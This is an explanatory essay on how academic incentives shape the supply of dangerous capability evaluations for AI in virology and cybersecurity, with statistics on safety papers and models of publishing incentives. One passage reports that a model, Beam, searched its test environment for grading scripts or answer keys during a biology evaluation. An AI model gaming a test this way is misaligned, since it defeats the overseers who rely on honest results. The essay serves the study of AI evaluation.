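# How academic publication norms affect the supply of dangerous capability evaluations

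## What is a dangerous capability evaluation, and what does it take to make one?

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI system can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent organisations run them too. The results affect whether a company releases the model and with what restrictions. Many of the people who know enough biology or computer security to write the tests work in universities, where careers depend on frequently publishing new work that anyone can read. Good evaluations are slow and expensive to make, and parts of them are kept secret. Judging whether academic habits hold evaluations back requires some knowledge of what the work involves.

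Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Testers reuse them to compare systems. In an agentic test, the model gets tools, such as the ability to run code, and works through a longer task by itself. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system.

### Capability, tendency and safeguards

What a model can do differs from what it tends to do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use "propensities" for the drives and goals that a model may pick up in training, and argue that nobody has even a theoretical method for measuring them. Capability is easier to measure, because a model that completes a task can do at least that much.

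In practice, the same test can provide evidence about both capability and tendency. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a biological design task that measured the design skill of the company's model, Beam. During the task, Beam searched its test environment for files that looked like grading scripts or expected answers. It found nothing useful, but the search is evidence about its tendencies.

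Safeguard tests, by contrast, measure whether the barriers around a capability work. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, runs one called BioTIER. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes it as a set of 542 prompts ranging from harmless to highly dangerous. The score depends on which prompts a model refuses, not on how much it knows.

Safeguards can prevent testers from measuring what a model is capable of. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one OpenAI model with different safeguards switched on. Four variants scored between about 59% and 62% on a virology benchmark, excluding questions they refused, but refusal rates on one high-risk agentic task ranged from 0% to 100%. A tester with access only to the fully guarded variant would have learned nothing from that task about what the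 model could do.

### The steps, and the Virology Capabilities Test

Making a dangerous capability evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause which harm, how they might do it, and where an AI system would help. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses threat modelling to set capability thresholds, then evaluations to measure whether a model has reached them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a capability threshold as a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safety measures. Developers use these thresholds because a model's abilities are easier to measure than the risk it poses.

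The thresholds can be vague. OpenAI's "High" level, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, covers capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". "Critical" covers capabilities that create an unprecedented route to severe harm. These definitions don't specify what to test, so someone has to pick tasks that stand in for the danger. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) adds that they must be able to justify why a model that passes makes the threat more likely.

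The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio published with the Center for AI Safety in April 2025, illustrates the remaining steps. Its makers wanted to know how much an AI system could help someone doing practical work with viruses, so they chose troubleshooting as the task. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that laboratory work depends on know-how that people pass on in lab meetings and hallway conversations, which exam-style questions miss. Each VCT question therefore describes an experiment, often with an image, and the answer is what went wrong or what to do next. The makers left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that they judged too hazardous. The remaining questions cover standard techniques that laboratories use every day for good ends, so a high score shows useful skill in a sensitive field but does not measure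 hazard directly.

SecureBio then recruited virologists to write the questions, many of them at a scientific conference because it could not explain enough in a cold email. Each had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was nearly six years. By SecureBio's count, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) puts the number of experts at 57, and neither account explains the difference. Other experts reviewed and edited every question double-blind, so writers and reviewers did not know each other's names. Non-experts then tried the questions using web search, and SecureBio removed those they could answer. In the end 322 questions remained, less than two-thirds of those written, and 221 of them included an image.

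A score means little without a human baseline. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to the fields in which they said they were strongest. AI Frontiers notes that none of them got a question they had helped to write or review.

That looks terrible for experts, and the scoring rule is part of the reason. In the multiple-response format, which Reflection AI describes for the 2026 edition of the test, each question has four to ten statements. The answer counts as correct only if it includes every true statement and no false one:

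accuracy = (questions where the chosen set exactly matches the answer key) ÷ (all questions)

There is no partial credit, so a random guess would be right one time in 16 on a question with four statements and one time in 1,024 on a question with ten. The experts' score of 22% is well above guessing, but low enough to raise a question about the answer key, which records the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio interprets the result to mean that single experts often miss the consensus, while models have absorbed it from their training data. That seems plausible, but it also means that the benchmark measures agreement with the key, and SecureBio did find a few questions on which AI systems consistently disagreed with the key.

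The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools or further training. Poor elicitation can hide a capability almost completely. Barnett and Thiergart cite CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common class of software flaw. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, the model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them over several attempts. An evaluation can therefore show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has no more. In biology, elicitation also requires removing refusals. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, OpenAI switched off its content filters and supplied a variant without trained-in refusals, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.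 An outside researcher with an ordinary account has to test the model with both the filters and the refusals in place.

In the first VCT results, from spring 2025, models already scored well above the experts. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to each of them, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. Justen (2025) tested 27 models in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* and found that the best score on the text-only part of the VCT more than quadrupled between models from November 2022 and models from April 2025.

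Scores have kept rising. In April 2026, SecureBio measured GPT-5.5 at 52.0%, above every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached about 61%. The latter figure excludes questions the model refused to answer. SecureBio now puts the expert baseline at 21.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, a 279-question revision that SecureBio built to be harder to game. This is evidence against the idea that the model was merely exploiting weak questions in the original.

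The last step is to compare the score with a threshold for danger. Beating virologists on VCT is striking, but nobody had defined it in advance as a dangerous level of capability. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological tests of eight AI developers and concluded that a poor benchmark score is reassuring, while a good one is ambiguous. They rated VCT as much more informative than the other common biology benchmarks but still would not infer from it that amateurs could build weapons. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set an explicit threshold at five times the score of people working with the internet alone. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, which is hard to interpret because Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. AI Frontiers has raised the concern that companies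 set their thresholds so high that a real virologist would count as harmless.

Laboratory evidence gives some support to Ho and Berg's caution. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts of a 2025 study in which novices did laboratory work with AI help, and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. The models dated from mid-2025, when the best models were already outscoring virologists on VCT. Newer models did better on the same points.

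VCT's questions are not on the open web, because publishing them could let models train on them and could spread sensitive knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that funded the work, says in *Latest from the FMF* that the dataset is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers who work on AI and biological safety. Releasing data only to people who pass a check is called gated access. SecureBio has been stricter since. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe three later biology benchmarks as non-public and say that SecureBio licenses evaluations to AI companies.

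### What the work costs

Most of VCT's cost was expert time, but other evaluations need materials that have a market price. In 2026 a client asked EquiStamp, a company that tests AI systems, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody had published, known as zero-days. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a single zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that rival bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws for a test with just twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, before any work on the test itself. A flaw also becomes less useful for testing once it is public, because a model can learn about it from the web. One AI company told Canal that its model could look for new flaws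 on the open internet instead, which is cheaper but means experimenting on other people's software.

Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an OpenAI test of whether a model can predict the outcomes of biology experiments. The test uses 21 results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet made public. The academics will presumably want to publish these results at some point, and the test items will then lose much of their value.

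Studies with human participants cost more per answer than benchmarks do, and a small one may be inconclusive. Reflection AI gave 20 novices five hours each to write a plan for a hazardous piece of virology, half with Beam and half with a rival model, Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero, and one person in the Kimi group produced about 85% of that group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the trial had no group working without AI, so it could not measure uplift in the strict sense. Reflection also says the result was not statistically significant.

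### How a conference reviews papers

An academic who builds an evaluation will usually want to publish it, which in machine learning mostly means at a conference such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Authors submit a paper by a fixed deadline, normally with their names removed. The organisers send it to several other researchers, who review it largely unpaid and score it on qualities such as soundness, originality and importance. The authors reply, and the reviewers may change their scores. An area chair, a more senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and the reply and recommends a decision, which the programme chairs make final. This takes months, and a rejected paper starts again at the next conference. Acceptances matter because hiring committees, funders and promotion panels seldom have time to read a candidate's work closely, so they count papers at well-known conferences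 instead. A doctoral student with none will struggle to get an academic post.

### The four parts of supply

The supply of dangerous capability evaluations has four parts, and a publishing rule could easily help one while hurting another.

*Number* is how many separate evaluations people make. Running an old benchmark on a new model does not add to it. Benchmarks also become less useful over time, because they can't distinguish between models that all score near the top. Ho and Berg judged that this had largely happened by June 2025 to two of the three public biology benchmarks that developers used most, the exception being VCT.

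*Coverage* is the range of threats and models that the evaluations include. Fifty tests of chemistry knowledge would not measure whether a model could help with cyberattacks. Some models may also go untested. Four of the eight developers in Ho and Berg's review (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information on whether they tested for biological risk.

*Quality* is how well a result tracks the danger it is meant to measure. It depends on every step above, from the threat model to the elicitation, but a reader of the finished paper can check only some of them. For example, a reader may be unable to tell from the headline score that the answer key was wrong or that the prompt was written carelessly.

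*Speed* covers both the time to build an evaluation and the time to run it on a new model. Running one can be quick. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. Some testers told Axios that they now get days where they used to get weeks. Building an evaluation is much slower, and developers keep releasing models in the meantime. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, could already beat the median virologist on VCT's questions, but VCT came out fourteen months later.

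## Who makes these evaluations, and where do they appear?

Two non-profits made the Virology Capabilities Test, and its latest scores come from testers' reports and company documents, not from conference proceedings. No complete register of dangerous capability evaluations exists to show whether this is normal. Measuring the supply means combining counts of conference papers, surveys of what companies publish and the histories of individual tests. All of these tend to miss work that nobody wrote up as a paper.

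### Safety papers at the main conferences

The largest conference count, from 2026, covers 55,794 papers and is meant to include every paper that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and that NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. AI safety here meant work on frontier systems and on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend). The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics.

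| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety is no longer a fringe subject at these conferences, but dangerous capability evaluation is a tiny part of it. Only 55 of the 2,328 safety papers (2.4%) fell under that topic, or 0.1% of all papers. Another three fell under biological risk, and some of those may be evaluations too. By comparison, 657 fell under interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

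The figure of 55 is probably too low, because a test's purpose is often unclear from the paper's title and abstract. One of the best-known examples comes from METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a human if the model succeeds at it half the time. Its abstract mentions dangerous capabilities only in the second-last sentence, so a language model or a person could reasonably classify the paper under general capabilities. Papers can also be counted by mistake, since many abstracts mention catastrophic risk to motivate work on something else.

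Still, the classifier would have to be very inaccurate to change this conclusion. If it missed two of every three dangerous capability evaluations, the true number would be 165, or 0.3% of accepted papers.

A bigger problem is that the count seems to leave out the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, an obvious place to publish evaluations. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2024 Venue Overview* lists 4,035 main-track acceptances, its *ICLR 2024 Venue Overview* lists 2,260 acceptances, and its *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* has 2,610 paper records. These add up to 8,905, exactly the table's 2024 total. NeurIPS (2024) reported another 460 acceptances in the datasets track that year. If just 5% of those were dangerous capability evaluations, one year of the track would add 23 papers to an eight-year total of 55.

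A full-text search of the roughly 2,300 safety papers in the count found that about 600 had a link to at least one organisation, training programme or funder on a list of safety groups. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026, so most of the growth has come from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. Conferences now attract hundreds of safety papers a year from these researchers, but very few are dangerous capability evaluations. This could be because of what academic careers reward, or because most machine learning researchers don't know subjects such as virology that some of these evaluations require.

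### Plenty of benchmarks, mostly about other things

The supply looks much larger when counted in benchmarks instead of papers. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026 and concludes that the field's main problem is fragmentation rather than scarcity. For example, many benchmarks report a "safety score" but calculate it in incompatible ways. Of the 195 benchmarks, 137 also had stale code repositories.

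Dangerous capability evaluations may still be scarce, because "safety benchmark" is a very broad category that includes tests of other things, such as whether a chatbot repeats stereotypes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, mostly from leading conferences, under a definition that includes fairness, privacy and ethics. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) mapped benchmark questions onto the four systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It found very uneven coverage and singled out misinformation and stereotyping as well covered.

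Solanke's catalogue shows that benchmarks can spread without a conference's approval. The largest category was preprints, which authors post online without peer review. It included 46 benchmarks, one of which, AdvBench, had more than 2,600 citations. Solanke gives the preprint share as 36%, presumably of the benchmarks with a known venue, since 46 is only 24% of all 195.

### What companies publish

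Academics write more safety papers than companies do, but companies devote a larger share of their output to safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 generative AI papers, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a keyword search and then a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 academic and 383 corporate. If each institution is credited only with its share of a paper's authors, safety makes up about 12% of academic output and 16% of corporate output. These percentages are rough because the totals differ between the study's tables.

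Company research concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while work on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Companies had far more influence per paper, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety work than any of the six universities.

Strauss and colleagues see the companies' focus on testing before release as a problem because it leaves the effects of products in use under-studied. But tests for dangerous capabilities are most useful before release. The study doesn't show how much of this testing concerned dangerous capabilities, because its "testing and evaluation" category includes ordinary performance benchmarks and checks on whether small changes to a prompt cause a model to make mistakes.

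Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, used a narrower definition. They looked for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024 on making AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and found 80. Nine of these, or 11%, were about safety evaluations, compared with 31 on better ways to train models with human feedback and 19 on interpretability. The nine could include tests of a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, so three of the richest AI companies published at most nine papers on dangerous capability evaluation in that period.

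That isn't because companies lack reasons to do the work. Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives:

- **Reputation.** A company can use good results to claim credibly that its models are safe, although a failed test could embarrass it.
- **Regulation.** Governments increasingly ask for safety tests, and a company that develops its own can influence what the tests look like.
- **Usefulness.** Getting a model to perform at its best in a test can teach the company how to make its models better in general.

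None of these requires a company to publish a paper. A regulator can read a private report, and lessons about improving models are worth more if competitors don't have them. Delaney and colleagues also mention that research may stay unpublished simply because staff don't want to write a paper.

The same incentives can lower the quality of evaluations. A company may prefer a test that its model will pass, and an outside tester may go easy on a company to keep it as a client. Delaney and colleagues therefore want governments and philanthropists to support evaluation research regardless of how much the companies do themselves.

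### Why the counts disagree

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) earlier estimated that safety makes up about 2% of AI research. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, nearly twenty times the number in the 2026 conference count. Most of the gap comes from differences in how safety was defined and which publications were searched. ETO searched hundreds of millions of scholarly articles and used a deliberately broad definition. In an earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, the main clusters of safety work included algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning. The conference count covers only three conferences and puts fairness in a separate class.

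In another count, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* found close to 4,000 safety papers published since 2020. It started from about 350 papers, gathered everything that cited at least three of them, and used a language model to pick out the safety research. This method covers work beyond the three conferences, but it can easily miss reports and blog posts outside the citation network.

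The share of safety papers that concern evaluation varies for similar reasons. It is 2.4% in the conference count, where the category covers only dangerous capabilities, and 11% in the company review, where the category also covers tendencies. Because the categories differ, the two figures can't be compared directly to judge whether companies are more interested in the subject than academics are.

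### Ten evaluations

Several well-known evaluations test knowledge or hacking skill. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from professional competitions in which teams solve hacking puzzles. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects.

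Others measure whether AI systems can do AI research, since a model that could do so might speed up the development of more dangerous ones. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents with human experts on research engineering. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 leading ICML 2024 papers from scratch.

Google DeepMind's 2024 suite is broader. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, describes the suite as covering cyber, self-reasoning and self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy and sustain itself). The suite also tested persuasion.

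| Evaluation | What it tests | Made by | Where it appeared | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cyber | Center for AI Safety and partners | ICML 2024 | All 3,668 questions |
| Google DeepMind's 2024 suite | Persuasion, cyber, self-proliferation, self-reasoning | Google DeepMind | Preprint, March 2024 | Paper with methods and results |
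| Cybench | Hacking-competition tasks | Stanford University | ICLR 2025 (oral) | All code and data |
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering | METR | ICML 2025 (spotlight) | Test environments, human results and code |
| Time-horizon study | Length of software task a model can complete | METR | NeurIPS 2025, main track | Paper, results and analysis code |
| PaperBench | Replicating AI research | OpenAI | ICML 2025 | Code |
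| CyberGym | Real software vulnerabilities | University of California, Berkeley | ICLR 2026 | Code and data |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | SecureBio and Center for AI Safety | Makers' own release, April 2025 | Questions, after a check |
| Three later SecureBio benchmarks | Biology | SecureBio | SecureBio's own reports | Licences for AI companies |
| OpenAI's unpublished-results test | Predicting biology experiments | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 system card | Description only |

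Top machine learning conferences accepted six of the ten after peer review, and two of those received special recognition. Cybench received an oral presentation at ICLR in 2025, a distinction ICLR gave to 86 of its 2,260 accepted papers the year before. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers dislike dangerous capability evaluations as such.

The subject strongly affects where an evaluation appears, though. Five of the six peer-reviewed evaluations are about hacking or about software and AI research, where the raw material is often already public: old competition puzzles, known software flaws or published papers. Computers can also do much of the scoring. Zhang and colleagues released everything because their tests had revealed no significant risks and they expected openness to help defenders more than attackers. WMDP is the only peer-reviewed biology evaluation, and it was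 accepted after its makers had removed the most sensitive material and used multiple-choice questions as a proxy. All three tests that depend on private biology questions or results appeared outside the conferences.

Only two of the six, Cybench and CyberGym, came from teams led by universities. METR made two, a company made one, and a non-profit led the other with academic partners. So conferences publish these evaluations, but mostly from people whose jobs don't depend on conference papers. The sample is small and favours famous tests, some of which became famous partly because a conference accepted them. It also omits evaluations that doctoral students started and dropped, and a list of those might look completely different.

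Conference acceptance also comes well after a test becomes available. METR posted the time-horizon study as a preprint on March 18, 2025, so others could use its method months before the study appeared at NeurIPS.

### What appears only in system cards and government reports

A lot of testing never becomes a paper. When a developer runs an existing evaluation on a new model, the result usually goes into a system card, the developer's own report on the model and its safety tests. Some evaluations appear only in such documents. For example, OpenAI's test with 21 unpublished biology results appears in a system card, and Reflection AI's trial with 20 novices appears in a technical report on the company's model. SecureBio likewise publishes its pre-release tests of OpenAI models as reports.

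None of the paper counts above fully includes this work. Strauss and colleagues counted research blog posts by Anthropic and OpenAI but excluded system cards. Delaney and colleagues counted only papers. The companies have therefore produced more dangerous capability evaluations than nine papers in 31 months would suggest, perhaps many more.

Other researchers do use these documents. *FUSE* counts system cards among the closest earlier work, but says that existing evaluations are specific to one developer, cover a single capability, or report results that can't be combined into one profile. Readers also often can't check the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, notes that developers and testers report chemical and biological evaluations in varying detail, or withhold the results because they are sensitive. It adds that chemical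 risks have received less attention than biological ones, and that comprehensive studies of how AI affects real weapons development are rare and expensive.

Governments also keep some of their evaluations private. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), government institutions and the major AI companies were building evaluations of hazardous capabilities, but these were private and covered a narrow range of misuse. The paper gave this as a reason for making a public test. Methods can be sensitive as well as questions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that techniques for drawing out more dangerous capabilities from a system could be risky to share.

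### Why absence from a conference doesn't prove rejection

Several kinds of evaluation are largely missing from the proceedings, including private biology tests and company trials with human participants. For most conferences, an outsider can't tell whether reviewers rejected these evaluations or their makers never submitted them.

Paper Copilot's figures show that few rejected submissions to NeurIPS and ICML are publicly visible. NeurIPS received 15,671 main-track submissions in 2024 and accepted 4,035. The public data include only 201 rejected papers, so more than 11,000 submissions are missing. ICML received 9,653 submissions that year, and Paper Copilot has review records for 2,610, about as many as the conference accepted. Outsiders would therefore not know if reviewers at either conference had rejected a dozen good biosecurity evaluations.

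ICLR is more open. For 2024, Paper Copilot lists 3,438 rejected and 1,655 withdrawn papers alongside the 2,260 acceptances. Someone could search those records for dangerous capability evaluations and compare their acceptance rate with that of other safety papers, which would test reviewer bias much better than any count of published work. The comparison group matters because most submissions are rejected anyway. NeurIPS accepted 25.8% of its main-track submissions in 2024.

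## What kind of work do academic rewards favour?

If academic rewards reduce the supply of dangerous capability evaluations, much of the effect probably occurs when a researcher with a few free months chooses between a careful evaluation and something quicker. Conference records can't show this directly because they don't include evaluations that nobody started. Economists and scientists have modelled this kind of choice, and experiments and interviews in machine learning give some evidence on how well the models fit.

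### Paying for what is easy to count

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them well. One example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes expected teachers to work harder on the basic skills in the tests and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests mostly don't measure.

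The argument depends on one main assumption: an hour of effort costs the worker the same on any task. With two tasks, the worker divides the hours to maximise:

(reward rate 1 × hours on task 1) + (reward rate 2 × hours on task 2) − cost of total hours

A worker who has two tasks and cares only about the reward spends each hour on the task with the higher rate. If nobody can measure the second task, its rate is zero, and a worker does it only out of interest or conscience. Raising the rate for the first task increases the reward a worker gives up by spending time on the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can work better than a bonus paid only for the measurable task. Where the tasks can be separated, they would give the easily measured ones to one worker and the rest to another.

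A hiring committee can easily count accepted papers, but it can't easily tell whether an evaluation's makers spent three days or three months trying to get a model to perform at its best. A professor with a permanent post has a nearly fixed wage, so the theory predicts the most distortion among doctoral students and junior researchers.

Trueblood, Allison and colleagues (2025), in *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform*, describe how papers came to serve as credentials. In 1830 the mathematician Charles Babbage proposed that the Royal Society publish a count of each member's articles, because he thought its medals were too subjective. By the middle of the century, applicants for the society's elected positions almost always submitted publication lists instead of written accounts of their contributions. Publishing now serves both to spread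 knowledge and to establish credentials, and Trueblood and colleagues argue that the second purpose pushes researchers towards novelty and away from reporting null results. They concede that chasing novelty might sometimes speed up progress. Their article is a set of perspectives and contains no new data, but they also observe that most institutions give little weight to research published without peer review. By that standard, a pre-release test report or a chapter of a system card would do little for an academic's career, however useful it was to the people deciding whether to release a model.

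### How weaker methods spread without cheating

Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker responds to rewards deliberately. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, showed that methods can get worse even if no researcher does so. They simulated 100 laboratories that never cheat. Each has a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100, and a power, *W*, which is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. More effort means slower work but fewer false positives:

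chance of starting a study in each round = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(*e*)

false-positive rate = *W* ÷ (1 + (1 − *W*) × *e*)

The simulation assumes that 10% of new hypotheses are true, and that journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. At the end of each round, the oldest laboratory in a random sample of ten closes. The laboratory with the most accumulated credit in another sample of ten founds a new one, which copies its founder's methods with occasional small changes.

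All laboratories start with an effort of 75 and a power of 0.8. Putting those values into the formulas, alongside the minimum effort of 1, shows why careful laboratories lose out:

| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a study in each round | 62.5% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| Studies with a publishable result | 12.5% | 68% |
| Papers per 100 rounds | 7.8 | 68 |
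| Published findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

In the simulation, a careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as a careful one, so it founds more laboratories. Over a million rounds, with statistical power held constant, average effort falls and false findings accumulate.

Smaldino and McElreath then tried to stop the decline by adding repeat studies of published findings (replications). A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit that finding had earned. Even making half of all studies replications only slowed the fall in effort, because some careless laboratories always escaped checking, and those few did best.

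*Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions* (Higginson and Munafò, 2016) models researchers who do plan their careers and reaches a similar result. The best strategy in the model is to spend most of their effort seeking novel findings, with studies so small that they have only a 10% to 40% chance of detecting a real effect. About half of the conclusions published under this strategy are wrong.

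There is some evidence of this pattern outside AI. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the five decades, although statisticians had complained about the problem since 1962.

The simulation fits evaluations only partly. Most of the careless laboratory's advantage comes from the rule against negative results. Speed alone would give it 1.6 times as many papers, and false positives multiply that by 5.4. A new benchmark doesn't need a positive result, since researchers can publish it whether models score 5% or 50%. Careless elicitation also tends to make a model look less capable, so a rushed evaluation may be more likely to miss a danger than to report one that doesn't exist. The effect of speed is smaller but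 carries over most easily, because careful groups produce fewer papers and so train fewer of the people who go on to run groups of their own.

### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

Reviewers could in principle correct for this by rewarding care. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, examined when they would. In their model, authors either plan their research around getting accepted or do exploratory work with less certain recognition. Reviewers either check a paper's important claims carefully or rely on cheap signals of merit. If *x* is the share of authors working for acceptance and *y* is the share of reviews that use cheap signals:

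authors' gain from working for acceptance = α + β*y*

reviewers' gain from using cheap signals = γ + κ*x*

Authors and reviewers gradually switch to whichever approach rewards them more. When α and γ are negative but β and κ are large enough to outweigh them, the community settles into one of two stable states, either exploratory work with careful reviewing or acceptance-oriented work with superficial reviewing. Suppose that α and γ are both −1 and that β and κ are both 2. If 20% of reviews rely on signals that take little effort to check, an author loses 0.6 by working for acceptance. If 80% do, the author gains 0.6. The figures are the same for reviewers, because acceptance-oriented papers take less work to produce, and a larger number of them leaves reviewers less time for each.

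This explains why a partial reform can fail. Suppose nearly everyone is in the bad state, and a conference persuades 30% of its reviewers to start checking carefully. The other 70% still judge papers by quick signals, so authors still gain 0.4 by working for acceptance. They keep doing so, the workload stays high, and the reformed reviewers gradually return to their old habits. A larger reform, even a temporary one, could have a lasting effect if it changed enough people's behaviour for the good habits to sustain themselves.

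Liu and colleagues present the model as a warning, not a forecast, and its numbers are illustrative, but some of its assumptions are realistic. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) points out that reviewers get little credit for careful feedback. The NeurIPS chairs acknowledge in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that existing reviewers may not be qualified to handle new topics. For example, a machine learning researcher can easily count the questions in a virology benchmark and the models its makers tested, but only a virologist can check the answer key.

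### Hours per accepted paper

A made-up example gives a sense of the size of the incentive. Suppose a quick benchmark paper takes 250 hours and a careful evaluation takes 1,000. A conference accepts 25% of each, and the researcher drops whatever it rejects. The acceptance rate is realistic, since the NeurIPS main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, or 24.5%. Then:

hours per accepted paper = hours per project ÷ chance of acceptance

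That comes to 1,000 hours for the quick benchmark and 4,000 for the careful evaluation. For a researcher who cares only about career credit, the careful evaluation is as worthwhile as the benchmark if it earns four times as much credit once accepted, or if the conference is four times as likely to accept it. The higher acceptance rate would have to be 100%, since the current rate is 25%. A combination, such as double the credit and double the chance of acceptance, would also be enough.

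The averages understate the problem for researchers early in their careers. In 4,000 hours, roughly two years of full-time work, a researcher could write 16 quick papers or make four careful evaluations. If acceptance decisions are independent, the chance of having no paper accepted is 1% for the quick papers and 32% for the evaluations. A doctoral student who wants an academic job might reasonably refuse that risk even if an accepted evaluation counted four times as much as a quick paper.

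### How much can care improve the odds?

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 the programme chairs sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. They agreed to accept 22, about half the number each accepted.

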